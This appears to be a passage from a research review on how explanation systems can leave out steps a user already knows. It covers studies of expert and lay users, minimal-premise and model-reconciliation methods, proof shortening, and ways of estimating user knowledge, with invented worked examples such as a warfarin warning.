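Junior staff looked for the domain knowledge that their seniors already had, while the seniors wanted to know how the system had handled the case, roughly as research on learning would predict. The five defence experts in the study by Blom and colleagues had similar preferences to the seniors. They disliked truisms but used the inference rules to check the reasoning.

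Arnold and colleagues call the junior staff "novices", but they were trained professionals, and the orchard owner's nephew would know far less. *Do Novice and Expert Users of Clinical Decision Support Tools Need Different Explanations?* (2020) uses the word similarly, for clinicians who treat wounds but aren't wound specialists. Studies like these compare more and less experienced insiders, so they probably understate how much background an outsider needs. What people chose to open also doesn't show what they needed. A manager who skipped a definition might have misremembered it, and a junior who opened one might have already known it.

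The survey of data analysis studies seems to contradict Arnold and colleagues. It reports that domain experts rely less on explanations of individual recommendations, because they can often decide by looking at the data, and care more about how the model works overall. Arnold and colleagues' insolvency experts were more interested than their juniors in explanations of the particular recommendation. The type of system may account for the difference. Senior members of a profession largely know how a system built from its rules works, but even long experience may not show them how a model works if it has found its own patterns in data. If so, domain experts want explanations of whatever their training hasn't taught them, whether that is how the system works in general or why it made a particular recommendation.

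Experts may also use familiar content to decide whether to trust a system. *Transparent AI* (2025) reports research by Han and others in which domain experts' trust depended on how well an explanation matched what they already knew, while laypeople's trust depended on how accurately it represented the model. Laypeople can't see inside the model in everyday use, so it's unclear how they could judge this. The result for experts is easier to understand, since a familiar fact such as the minus 2 threshold gives the orchard owner something to check the program against. But she may then trust the program because it agrees with her, even if the explanation misdescribes how the program reached its conclusion.

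In the insolvency experiment, people were more likely to follow the system's recommendation when explanations were available. Among the experts, those who used the explanations of the result more also followed the recommendation more. The experiment doesn't establish whether they were right to follow it, since that depends on whether the recommendation was good.

Lay users seem easier to satisfy than experts. *Explainable AI in Usable Privacy and Security* (2025) reports that lay users often agree with language models' judgments in specialist fields, while experts disagree more often. It describes the models' output as wordy and general, with little of the reasoning an expert would give. Lay users may be unable to notice that this reasoning is missing.

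Medical studies that directly compare laypeople with experts are still small. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers to questions phrased as a patient might ask them, and the researchers calculated how closely the two groups' average scores agreed across questions. This helps show whether the groups favour the same answers, but not how much background each group needs, because physicians could agree with laypeople on which answers are best and still need only half of what each answer said.

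### People who know the particular answer

Someone without any training can know the answer to a particular question, so training is only a rough guide to what information is redundant for a reader. Two recent studies instead asked people what they knew about each item.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people saw an AI system's verdicts on claims. Each verdict came with no explanation, with reasons for it, or with an explanation of the system's uncertainty. People had no prior knowledge of the claim in 58% of cases. The table shows how useful they found the system's output.

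| Explanation | No knowledge of the claim | At least some knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | 4.83 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 5.24 | 5.04 |
| The system's uncertainty | 4.99 | 4.96 |

Giving reasons for the verdict raised the average rating by 0.64 points among people who knew nothing about the claim and by 0.21 among those who knew something. Only the larger gain was statistically reliable, though this doesn't prove that the two gains differ. The benefit to ratings seems to shrink as people know more, without the reversal that researchers found in learning.

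*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured whether people could tell if a language model's answer was correct. The participants had no expertise in the subjects, but for each problem they reported whether they knew the answer immediately, might solve it with more time, or couldn't solve it. People who couldn't solve a problem did much better with an explanation than with the answer alone, whether the explanation was the model's reasoning, a summary of it, or arguments both for and against the answer.

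The researchers argue that people who know the answer can check it without help, but their own figures give some reason for caution. When people said they knew the answer immediately and saw arguments for and against it, they judged the model's answer correctly only 61.5% of the time, and the rate of false trust in wrong answers was 28.6%. Either many of them didn't know the answer as well as they thought, or the arguments led them to change their minds. A system that omitted the explanation because people said they knew the answer would be relying on knowledge that some of them may not have had.

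### Explanations that people like and explanations that teach

A system might be able to learn from ratings how much background each type of user needs, but only if the explanations people rate highly also help them. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations by language models can teach people a strategy for finding faults. In one task, an electrical circuit has exactly one faulty part, and the learner must choose which test to run first. The best test splits the possible faults most evenly, because either result then rules out about half of them.

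The researchers scored each choice by the information that it was expected to provide:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

*p* is the fraction of possible faults in the smaller group after a test splits them. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four has *p* = 0.5 and scores 1, while one that splits them one and seven has *p* = 0.125 and scores about 0.54. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the best available test in each problem scored 1.

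To produce the explanations, a program first learned the strategy as a set of logical rules. Several language models then described the rules in plain English, and another model combined the descriptions. Other language models rated the results on qualities such as helpfulness, depth and level of detail, and scored them higher than explanations that researchers had written from templates for earlier studies. Human experts checked the best-scoring explanations for mistakes before using them.

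The analysis covered 144 people. During training, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also received language models' explanations, and 42 received short ones written by experts. Everyone then solved 15 problems about electrical circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ reliably on any of the three types of problem, although the models' explanations had scored well with other language models.

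The short explanations may have helped some people. Ai and colleagues divided participants by their scores on the first problem. Among the 56 with better scores, those given expert-written explanations did much better on the circuit problems than those given none (*d* = 1.08), and better than those given the language models' explanations (*d* = 0.97). For the other two types of problem, a similar advantage appeared only after the researchers also divided people by reading time and, in one case, looked only at difficult problems.

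These analyses were exploratory, and comparing many small groups can easily produce a difference by chance. A good score on one problem is also a poor measure of what someone knows. The result fits the idea that stronger learners need only the central rule, which the short explanations gave them. But the two sets of explanations also differed in wording and structure, and nobody tested the same explanation with and without its familiar parts.

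No person's opinion went into the language models' judgments, so they are not satisfaction ratings. But people's preferences can be misleading too. Delarue and colleagues asked 66 participants to rank three ways of explaining a book recommendation: a diagram, a sentence, and a chart of how much each feature had contributed. The diagram got the most first-place votes (29), but participants scored higher on understanding with the sentence, partly because it stated that the book was similar to others the person had read, and one of the questions asked whether similarity was the reason.

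*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) describes research by Buçinca and others in which people trusted one of two decision aids more and rated it as more helpful, but made better decisions with the other.

Lay users may be especially likely to mistake an easy explanation for an adequate one. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), lay readers consistently preferred language models' explanations to human-written ones, even though the models' scored lower on measures based on expert advice about health communication. The researchers suggest that the models' explanations seemed complete because they had a clear structure and neutral tone. Schuff and colleagues describe an experiment by Scharrer and others in which laypeople read either easy or difficult scientific arguments.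 The easy ones convinced them more and made them underestimate how limited their own knowledge was.

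## How can a system work out which steps to leave out?

The orchard owner and her nephew need different parts of the same proof trace. Researchers have proposed several ways for a program to select those parts, given a description of what each person knows. Most of these methods are based on the idea that an explanation should add just enough to the user's knowledge for the conclusion to follow.

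### The smallest set of missing premises

Call the system's premises P, its conclusion c, and everything the user knows K. The explanation is then the smallest set X of premises from P such that

K ∪ X ⊨ c

The symbol ⊨ means that c follows logically, so if everything in K and X is true, c must be true too. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (Dominik and Drechsler, 2026) adopts a similar definition from earlier work by Fey and others but doesn't require X to be the smallest such set. The paper's own procedure makes little use of the definition. It looks up the part of a system's specification that matches the event, regardless of what the person asking already knows.

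Suppose a system warns a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, that the painkiller ibuprofen puts her at risk of serious bleeding. This invented system has four premises:

1. The patient takes warfarin.
2. Warfarin makes blood clot slowly.
3. Ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed.
4. A drug that can make the stomach bleed puts anyone whose blood clots slowly at risk of serious bleeding.

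The first premise is a situational fact, the next two are domain knowledge, and the last is an inference rule. The table shows what the system should tell four different readers.

| Reader | Premises the reader knows (K) | Premises the system should state (X) |
|---|---|---|
| The patient, who has no medical training | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Her son, who doesn't know what she takes | None | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
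| A pharmacist without her medication list | 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| Her doctor | 1, 2, 3, 4 | None |

The patient needs all three missing premises, because the conclusion doesn't follow if any is absent. The pharmacist needs only the sentence "The patient takes warfarin." Their explanations share no sentence, so nothing in P is background for everyone.

The result also depends on how the system's builders wrote its premises. Suppose they had added a fifth: "Ibuprofen puts anyone who takes warfarin at risk of serious bleeding." The smallest explanation for the patient would then be this one sentence instead of three, but it wouldn't tell her why the combination is dangerous. If she later read that another painkiller can make the stomach bleed, she would have no reason to avoid it.

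K must also exclude whatever the patient believes only because the system has just told her. If she trusts the system, she believes the warning as soon as she reads it. The conclusion would then be part of K and would follow from K without any explanation.

False beliefs cause a different problem. Suppose the patient is sure that ibuprofen never makes the stomach bleed. Premise 3 contradicts this, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. The system could therefore state premise 3 alone and pass the test, even though the patient still wouldn't know what warfarin does. Dominik and Drechsler handle such cases with a separate operation, in which X overwrites the beliefs it contradicts.

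### When nothing is missing

The doctor in the last row of the table knows all four premises. Suppose she suggests ibuprofen for the patient's sore knee without thinking of the warfarin. Because the conclusion follows from what she knows, X is empty and the system explains nothing. But a reminder that the patient takes warfarin would probably be enough for her to make the connection.

The rule treats people as if they had already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. By this standard, anyone who has learned the rules of chess knows whether White can always force a win.

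The assumption also affects readers who lack some premises. Premises 1 and 2 imply that this patient's blood clots slowly, but X contains only premises, so the system would never state this intermediate conclusion. The patient can probably manage without it, but a proof may have dozens of premises and many steps between them and the conclusion.

This happens in practice with ontologies, which are formal descriptions of a field's terms and how they relate. Since 2008, the ontology editor Protégé has been able to show a minimal set of statements that together imply a conclusion. Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2022) write in *Evonne* that it is often not obvious why the conclusion follows from such a set. Newer tools therefore also show the steps in between.

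One could fix the rule by replacing "c follows from K and X" with "this reader will work out c from K and X". But the system would then need to know both what each reader knows and how well they reason.

### Scoring concepts by difficulty

An older method avoids the problem by using the user's level of expertise instead of working out what follows logically. Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* described a prototype in 1982 that explained chains of medical causes to doctors and students. Users gave their level of expertise as a number from 1 to 10, and the prototype needed no other information about them.

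Whoever built the knowledge base gave each concept a score for complexity and another for importance. The program mentioned a concept if its complexity equalled the user's expertise or exceeded it by up to two points. It also mentioned any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's expertise. It always included the first and last concepts in the chain, and it linked the concepts that remained.

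The table applies these rules to Wallis and Shortliffe's example, which explains how hyperparathyroidism (overactive glands in the neck) causes kidney stones. They give the explanations for users at levels 3 and 6. The last column shows what the same rules would produce for a user at level 9.

| Concept, from first cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | Level 3 | Level 6 | Level 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
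| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | – | – | Shown |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | – | Shown | – |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | – | Shown | – |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | Shown | Shown | – |
| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | – | Shown | – |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | – | – | – |
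| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Shown | Shown | Shown |

The user at level 3 learns that hyperparathyroidism raises blood calcium, which causes kidney stones. At level 6, blood calcium is too simple to include based on complexity alone, but the explanation still mentions it because it is important. Users can also ask for more detail, which raises the upper limit on complexity by another two points.

Wallis and Shortliffe's program omits concepts that are too difficult as well as ones that are too simple. If each link in the chain were a premise, the smallest-set rule would give a newcomer all seven links, including the one about cyclic AMP. The program gives a newcomer two, and generates a new statement to connect the remaining concepts.

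At level 9, however, the explanation is that hyperparathyroidism raises cyclic AMP, which causes kidney stones. A specialist could fill in the missing steps, but cyclic AMP is a strange one to mention. The program is built on the assumption that people with more expertise want harder concepts, but a specialist might only want to know which of several possible causes applies to the patient.

A single number also can't describe someone who knows a lot about drugs and little about hormones. Wallis and Shortliffe suggest keeping separate ratings for different parts of a field, and correcting a rating when a user asks about something the rating implied they knew. Wallis and Shortliffe don't report testing the prototype with users.

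They also point out that no method of selection can include knowledge that was never put into the system. MYCIN, an earlier program that advised doctors on infections, had a rule recommending two antibiotics together for a serious infection. The rule didn't mention that the drugs work better in combination, because MYCIN could reach the right answer without that fact. Experts knew the reason, but a novice who needed it couldn't get it from MYCIN's rules. MYCIN's builders had left out the background, much as the builders of the warfarin system would if they wrote only the fifth premise.

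### Shortening proofs

Programs that prove theorems have a related difficulty, because their steps are often much smaller than the ones people take. Suppose 7 belongs to a set A, and A is a subset of B. To prove that 7 belongs to B, a program might first replace "subset" with its definition, that everything in A is also in B, then apply this to 7, and only then draw the conclusion.

In the 1990s, Xiaorong Huang proposed rewriting such proofs at what he called the assertion level, where a single step applies a whole definition or theorem. The proof then becomes "7 is in B, because A is a subset of B." This drops the small logical steps. It assumes only that readers can apply a definition they have in front of them, so it needs no information about the individual user.

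Helmut Horacek went further and omitted steps that a particular audience could be expected to infer. This comes closer to repairing the smallest-set rule, but it requires a model of the audience's reasoning. Blom and colleagues' three simplifying rules belong to the same tradition but don't use such a model.

Finding the shortest proof can be difficult. *Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2021) examines how the difficulty depends on how "short" is defined. It assumes that another program has already listed the possible steps, and considers the case where this list is manageable in size.

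If a proof's length is the number of different statements in it, deciding whether there is a proof below a given length is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves such problems in time that always stays within a fixed power of the problem's size. But the problem is much easier if the length counts a statement every time the proof uses it. Reusing a statement then doesn't shorten the proof, so a program can find the shortest proof of each statement separately and combine them. Finding the proof with the fewest steps between any premise and the conclusion is also easy.

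These measures treat all readers alike. They can favour a proof that is short overall but has one difficult step, and they count a truism the same as a fact the reader has never heard.

### Hiding what uses only familiar terms

Alrabbaa and colleagues added a simple user model to Evonne, a program that displays proofs about ontologies. Users can list the terms they know, called the known signature, and Evonne then hides the proof of any statement that contains only those terms. For example, if the list includes "gland" and "sebaceous gland", Evonne can display the statement that a sebaceous gland is a gland without its proof.

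If Σ is the list of terms and O the ontology, this amounts to assuming that

K = {every statement that follows from O and uses only terms in Σ}

Evonne's method therefore assumes that people who recognise the terms know everything the ontology implies about them. This may be reasonable for an anatomist who knows the word "gland". But the patient on warfarin knows the words "warfarin", "ibuprofen" and "bleeding", and if the method treated these as familiar terms, it could leave out the whole reason for the warning.

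The researchers tested how much the method shortens proofs in SNOMED CT, a large medical ontology. For the known terms, they used four existing vocabularies, including one for general practitioners. They sampled 500 conclusions for each vocabulary, considering only those whose proof task used at least five of the vocabulary's terms.

Hiding familiar material shortened 770 of the 2,000 proofs. In 91 of these, only the conclusion was left, because it contained only known terms. The user would see a statement with no explanation, as the doctor does in the warfarin case. The average length of the other 679 fell to between 68% and 93% of the original, depending on the vocabulary.

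Many proofs stayed the same length even though most of their terms were on the list. A statement counts as known only if every term in it is familiar, so a few unfamiliar terms spread through a proof can prevent Evonne from hiding any of it. The experiment measured only proof length, and Alrabbaa and colleagues note that finding out how well Evonne helps people understand proofs would require an evaluation with users.

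### Correcting what the user believes about a plan

Planning programs choose a series of actions to reach a goal, but their users may have wrong beliefs about what those actions require. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) propose that the program should explain a plan by correcting those beliefs, which they call *model reconciliation*.

The program has a model of the task, which covers the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. It also has a second model of what the user believes about all this. Its plan is the cheapest possible in its own model. If the plan isn't the cheapest in the user's model, the user may wonder why the program chose it. The program then searches for the smallest set of corrections to the user's model after which

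cost of the plan = cost of the cheapest plan

where both costs are calculated in the corrected model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) keeps essentially this definition.

In one example, a robot called Fetch has to carry a block to another place. The user expects it to pick up the block, move and put the block down, but it also tucks in its arm before it moves. The user's model is wrong in three ways:

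- The user doesn't know that the robot must tuck in its arm before moving.
- The user doesn't know that it must also lower its body.
- The user doesn't know that tucking in the arm lowers the body automatically.

The first fact alone is the smallest sufficient explanation. Once users know it, they can see that every action in the robot's plan is necessary, so the program leaves out the other two facts.

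This method needs far more information about the user than Evonne's list of terms. It leaves out every difference between the two models that doesn't affect whether this plan looks best. Unlike the basic smallest-set rule, it can also correct false beliefs by deleting them from the user's model.

But what the program leaves out can cause trouble later. The claim that a plan is the best one may no longer follow when facts are added, unlike a conclusion in ordinary logic. Suppose the user later learns that Fetch must lower its body before moving, but still doesn't know that tucking in the arm does this. The plan now seems impossible, because it has no separate action for lowering the body.

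Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if none of the remaining differences could undo it in this way. In the Fetch example, the program could make its explanation monotonic by adding that tucking in the arm also lowers the body. A fact that isn't needed to answer a single question may therefore be worth including for someone who will work with the robot for months.

The researchers assume that the program already has the user's model and that the user can plan as well as the program can. The second assumption is harmless for a plan with four actions. But for a delivery schedule with hundreds, a person could have an accurate model and still not understand why the plan is the best one. The program would find no differences to correct, so it would offer no explanation.

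Several explanations may also tie for the fewest corrections, so the program can't choose between them by counting corrections alone. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a review of the field, reports that users value some of these explanations more than others, even when they are equivalent in theory.

### Explanation relative to what someone knows

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of explanation in 2005 that has the listener's knowledge built in. They represent what a person knows as the set of situations that the person still considers possible. Roughly, a fact explains an event for that person if it meets four conditions:

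- The event happened in all of those situations, so the person already accepts that it happened.
- In every one of them where the fact is true, it is a sufficient cause of the event.
- No smaller part of the fact would do as well.
- The fact is true in some of the situations and false in others, so the person doesn't already know it.

Suppose someone knows that the barn burned down and that there was oxygen in it, but not whether a match or faulty wiring caused the fire. The oxygen is present in every situation this person considers possible, so it fails the fourth condition, while the match passes. In the laboratory whose staff keep oxygen out, an investigator might know about a spark but not about a leak that let oxygen in. For that investigator, the oxygen can be the explanation, but the spark can't because it is already known.

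The method therefore requires information about which possibilities the user has ruled out, and it omits whatever is true in all the remaining ones. As Dominik and Drechsler summarise the definition, an explanation can contain causal laws as well as events. This matters for the patient on warfarin, because she knows she takes the drug but doesn't know what it does.

The definition improves on the smallest-set rule in two ways. First, the explanation doesn't have to be empty when the listener already accepts the conclusion. Second, the explanation has to be a cause, whereas a premise can imply a conclusion without causing it. For example, a falling barometer may be good evidence of a storm, but it doesn't explain the storm.

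But it doesn't help the doctor, because she knows every relevant fact and law. None of them is true in some of her possible situations and false in others, so nothing can meet the fourth condition.

### Do people want the smallest explanation?

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people explain plans the way its method does. Participants saw a robot's route through a damaged building and a teammate's outdated map. They had to mark changes on the map to show that the route was possible and the best available. Each participant explained 12 routes.

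The 12 participants who could mark as much as they liked mostly gave all the differences between the maps. Another 10, told to use as little information as possible, mostly gave the smallest set that made the route look best. People can evidently find the smallest explanation, but these participants didn't choose it unless asked. The researchers suggest that the maps may have had too few differences for a full list to be a burden, and participants had no time limit.

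Participants were also more convinced that the map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. When participants could write freely, many added their own comments. Perhaps they didn't trust their teammate to see why a blocked corridor made this route the best one, whereas the formal method assumes the teammate will see it.

In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues asked 20 people why a plan became slower or impossible after the researchers added a restriction. The researchers expected each explanation to cite a single cause. Of the 151 explanations that cited any feature of the task, 71 cited one and 80 cited more than one. The researchers still recommend that systems give minimal explanations.

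The result is less of a problem for minimal explanations than it seems, because an explanation can cite two causes and still contain nothing superfluous. In one task, a driver had to deliver meat that would spoil after 21 minutes without refrigeration. Using an unrefrigerated truck took longer because the driver had to visit the butcher first. Someone who didn't know that the truck was unrefrigerated or that the meat would spoil would need to be told both.

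These studies looked at what people say when they explain, but speakers may leave out things that listeners would like to hear. In *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2022) instead interviewed 10 readers who often worked with the logic behind ontologies, and had them compare pairs of proofs. Most of the proofs came from Evee, a set of tools that also supplies Evonne's proofs, and the rest from an older plug-in for Protégé.

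In one comparison, six of ten people found a high-level proof easier to understand than a detailed one, one preferred the detailed proof, and three saw no difference. In another, seven found the steps of the older plug-in's proof easier than those of a proof that Evee had optimised for size, while two preferred the optimised proof. But in a third, where Evee's optimised proof was shorter and also had simpler steps, all ten preferred it to the plug-in's.

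The researchers also asked whether a long proof with simple steps is easier than a short one with intricate steps. Some participants said yes, some said yes only up to a certain length, and others said no because a short proof gives a better overview. All were experts in the logic, and they judged how easy the proofs were without taking a test. The study didn't include the known signature, so it doesn't show whether readers benefit when a program hides what they know.

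### Smaller steps and easier steps

Two papers from November 2025 are about *step-wise explanations*, which break a long argument into a series of small deductions. In a Sudoku, for example, each step might fill in one cell and highlight the numbers and rules that determine it.

Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, produce such explanations from the proofs of constraint solvers, programs that look for a solution that satisfies a set of rules. When no solution exists, the solver can print a proof of this, but it is meant for another program to check. The researchers first remove steps about variables that the software created for its own use, since the user has never seen them. They also remove steps that nothing later depends on.

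The system can then remove unnecessary reasons from each remaining step. It assumes that the step's conclusion is false, looks for the smallest set of reasons that contradicts this assumption, and removes the others. It can limit the search to the reasons the solver gave, or search all the rules and earlier results.

The table gives averages for 100 Sudoku puzzles that have no solution. The last row shows results for an earlier method that builds the explanation one step at a time.

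| Method | Number of steps | Rules used in the hardest step |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unused steps only | 85.9 | 7.5 |
| Also minimise the solver's reasons | 82.0 | 4.2 |
| Also search all possible reasons | 62.6 | 3.4 |
| Earlier method | 37.2 | 1.2 |

The earlier method gave the simplest explanations, but the fastest new method was about 100 times quicker. On scheduling problems, minimising the reasons made the new methods' explanations almost as short as the earlier method's.

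This procedure removes what the argument doesn't need, whether or not the user knows it. It could also apply the smallest-set rule. K and X imply c exactly when K, X and the denial of c can't all be true, so a program could treat K as fixed and search for the smallest X that produces the contradiction. Bleukx and colleagues didn't include a user's knowledge, and they measured explanations only by size.

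A longer explanation can be easier to follow than a shorter one. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) compare two explanations of why a Sudoku cell must contain a 6. The first uses four known numbers and three rules, seven items in all. The second uses eight known numbers and one rule, nine items in all, but they consider it easier because the reader only has to see that 6 is the one number missing from a group of nine cells.

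They therefore let a program learn what each user finds easy. It gives every explanation a score, with lower scores being better:

score = w₁ × (number of known numbers) + w₂ × (number of rules)

The real system distinguishes more features, such as whether a rule concerns a row, a column or a block. The user repeatedly chooses between two explanations, and after each choice the program adjusts the weights:

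new weight = old weight + η × (count in the rejected explanation − count in the chosen one)

Here η controls how fast the program learns. Suppose both weights start at 1 and η is 0.2. The explanation with seven items scores 7 and the one with nine scores 9, so the program picks the shorter one, which has the lower score. If the user chooses the longer one, the weight for known numbers falls to 0.2 and the weight for rules rises to 1.4. The longer explanation now scores 3 and the shorter one 5. Foschini and colleagues also rescale the counts so that features with large numbers don't dominate.

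Thirty people trained the program and then compared the explanations it chose with the smallest ones on a new Sudoku. After 10 training comparisons, they preferred the smallest explanation 52% of the time and the program's 25% of the time. They preferred the program's 70.7% of the time after 30 comparisons and 72.6% after 50.

This is good evidence that people don't always prefer the smallest explanation, at least in Sudoku. But the participants only chose what they preferred and didn't take a test of understanding. The weights also describe which kinds of reasoning a person finds easy, not which facts they already know. A Sudoku player can see every relevant number on the grid, but the pharmacist can't see the patient's medication list.

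Training also takes effort from users. Each participant spent between 45 and 90 minutes judging around 400 pairs of explanations, including those used for the evaluation. A patient who wants to know whether she can take ibuprofen won't compare even 30 pairs first. A system could learn from earlier users instead, but it would still have to work out whether she was more like the patients or the pharmacists among them.

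## How can a system tell what its user already knows?

To leave out familiar steps, a system needs a *user model*, an estimate of what a particular user knows or believes. It can build one by asking the user, assigning them to a group such as "lay" or "expert", remembering earlier exchanges, or inferring what they know from how they write. People who explain things must also make this kind of estimate, and experiments with them show how much a wrong one matters.

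### How well people judge what others know

The curse of knowledge should lead experts to expect too much of laypeople, and it often does. *Improving Instructional Explanations in Netbased Communication Between Experts and Laypersons* (Wittwer, 2005) describes a study by Hinds in which mobile phone experts underestimated how long novices would need for an unfamiliar task. But experts can also expect too little. Bromme, Rambow and Nückles found that computer experts underestimated how many laypeople knew certain technical terms that most laypeople know.

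*Can Experts Benefit from Information about a Layperson's Knowledge* (Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl, 2004) tested whether better information helps by pairing 60 computer science students, as experts, with 60 students of psychology and the humanities, as laypeople. The laypeople first took a test of computer knowledge. They then sent their partner six questions, such as why a printer prints only one part of a web page, and could write back as often as they liked. Some experts saw their partner's test results, some saw no results, and some unknowingly saw those of a randomly chosen earlier participant.

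| What the expert saw | Layperson's gain in knowledge (answers scored 0 to 3) | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's results | 1.52 | 2.15 |
| Nothing | 0.99 | 4.35 |
| Someone else's results | 0.80 | 4.70 |

When experts had accurate information about what laypeople knew, the laypeople learned more and asked half as many questions. The reminder that a layperson was reading did not produce this benefit on its own, because experts who were given someone else's results got the same reminder.

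Wittwer's dissertation reports a second experiment with 45 pairs that separated the two kinds of mistake. All the laypeople had moderately low knowledge. The screen showed either their true level on a six-point scale or a level two points too high or too low.

| Level shown to the expert | Gain in knowledge (out of 18) | Questions about something the expert wrote | Requests for further information | Technical terms used by the expert |
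|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 8.47 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 15.60 |
| Too high | 6.23 | 2.40 | 1.40 | 19.87 |
| Too low | 6.37 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 11.13 |

Both mistakes reduced learning by about a quarter, but this doesn't show that telling people what they already know does as much harm as leaving out what they need. Laypeople whose knowledge was underestimated had little trouble understanding the answers. Wittwer suggests that the answers contained too little that was new, so the harm may have come from what the experts left out to keep things simple. An explanation that includes a truism without leaving anything else out would not have this fault.

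Experts could avoid some of these mistakes by checking what people know, but they often don't. Alty and Coombs found in recorded conversations at computer advice services that advisers rarely tried to find out what their clients knew, and often repeated things clients had already understood. *Diagnosis and repair?*, by Jucks, Brummernhenrich and colleagues, describes a similar problem in online medical advice. Advisers generally don't notice a layperson's misconceptions, and when they do, they may give the correct information without explaining what was wrong. A patient who is sure that ibuprofen never makes the stomach bleed would need the adviser to explain what is wrong with that belief.

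### Asking the user

The experiments with computer experts support the simplest method, which is to find out what users know before explaining anything. Those experiments used a test to measure what laypeople knew, but in an earlier study by Nückles and Stürz, laypeople rated their own knowledge. They too learned more and wrote back about half as often when the expert could see the ratings.

People's ratings of their own knowledge are fairly informative on average. In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), 40 students used a chatbot to research topics in chemistry, computer science and business. On a quiz afterwards, students who considered themselves novices in a field averaged between 5.1 and 5.8 out of 9, while self-rated proficient or expert students averaged more than 7. The students had just spent 25 minutes on each topic, so the quiz partly measured what they had just learned.

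But self-ratings can change quickly. Some students raised theirs as a topic became familiar, or lowered them when they came across a concept they had never heard of. People are also sometimes wrong about whether they know a particular fact. For example, some say they know an answer and then misjudge whether the model's answer is correct.

A narrower question may therefore be more useful than a general rating. In the 2004 experiment, the screen also showed how well the layperson understood two technical terms relevant to each problem. The warfarin system could ask, "Do you know what warfarin does?" rather than "How much do you know about medicine?" But asking about every premise would take more of the patient's time than the full explanation would. Asking also wouldn't help the doctor who knows all the premises but hasn't thought of the warfarin.

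### Assigning the user to a group

A system can guess what someone knows from their occupation alone. This works well when people in that occupation differ sharply from others in how likely they are to know a fact. Pharmacists, for example, are much more likely to know the effects of warfarin. Guessing from occupation works badly for facts about a particular situation, because a pharmacist is no more likely than anyone else to know which medicines a stranger takes.

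A user's general background seems to be poor evidence of what they know about a particular topic. Park and colleagues gave a language model each student's query, along with the student's age, gender, nationality, languages, field and year of study, and use of AI. They had it predict how the student had rated their own expertise on the query's topic, from 1 ("novice") to 5 ("expert"). Its predictions were off by 1.25 levels on average. Always predicting "novice" would have been off by only about 0.95, because the students had rated themselves as novices for 651 of the 1,270 queries.

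Such guesses can also be unfair. *HALF* (2025) uses a test from earlier work by Weissburg and others to check whether language models choose simpler or more complex explanations depending on who the learner is. For each of 928 topics, the model picks one of five explanations of increasing complexity for a learner described only as male or female and as Western, Arab or Asian. These descriptions don't indicate what the learner knows about the topic, so a model that consistently gave one group simpler explanations would be relying on a stereotype.

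### Remembering earlier exchanges

A system that deals with the same person for months can keep a record of what that person has said and seen. Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) propose this for household robots in *Finding Uncommon Ground*. They assume that people who ask a robot why it did something usually expected it to do something else. The robot's reasoning must then include a fact or rule that the person doesn't share, and the explanation should state it.

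In one example, a robot has helped someone bake a birthday cake, which has to stay cool until the evening. The cake is too big for the fridge, so the robot puts it outside on the patio. If the person asks why, the answer "The cake needs to be kept cool" would be true but useless, because the person already knows that.

The right answer depends on what the person doesn't know. Someone who expected to find the cake in the fridge may not know that it doesn't fit. Someone who knows this may have expected the robot to use the hallway, not realising that the patio is much cooler than on previous days. The robot's reasoning is the same in both cases, but the first person needs to hear about the size of the cake and the second about the temperature outside.

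The robot can't tell which of these beliefs the person lacks, so it scores each one by how much evidence there is that the person shares it, then explains the one with the lowest score. The table shows how this might work for the person who expected the hallway.

| What the robot takes to be true | Evidence that the person agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will eat the cake later | The person told the robot | 3 |
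| The kitchen is warm | The person has been in the kitchen | 2 |
| Food that doesn't fit in the fridge can go elsewhere | The robot has done this before and the person didn't object | 1 |
| The patio is cool today | None | 0 |

The robot would therefore say that it is cool outside. This is more practical than model reconciliation as Chakraborti and colleagues first described it, because the robot only has to rank the beliefs it used and doesn't need a complete model of the person's beliefs.

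Spillner and colleagues did not test their proposal on people. They acknowledge that several beliefs may have no support, that the person may disagree with more than one, and that people change their minds. The lowest score in the table also rests on weak evidence, because someone who didn't object to where the robot put the leftovers may not have noticed. And the method is of little help with a first-time user, because the robot has no record of them.

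### Inferring knowledge from how someone writes

A system by Park and colleagues, also called *ExPerT*, estimates expertise separately for each query. It gives a language model the query and a summary of how the person typed it, including pauses between keys, typing speed and the number of corrections. The idea is that people type familiar technical terms more fluently.

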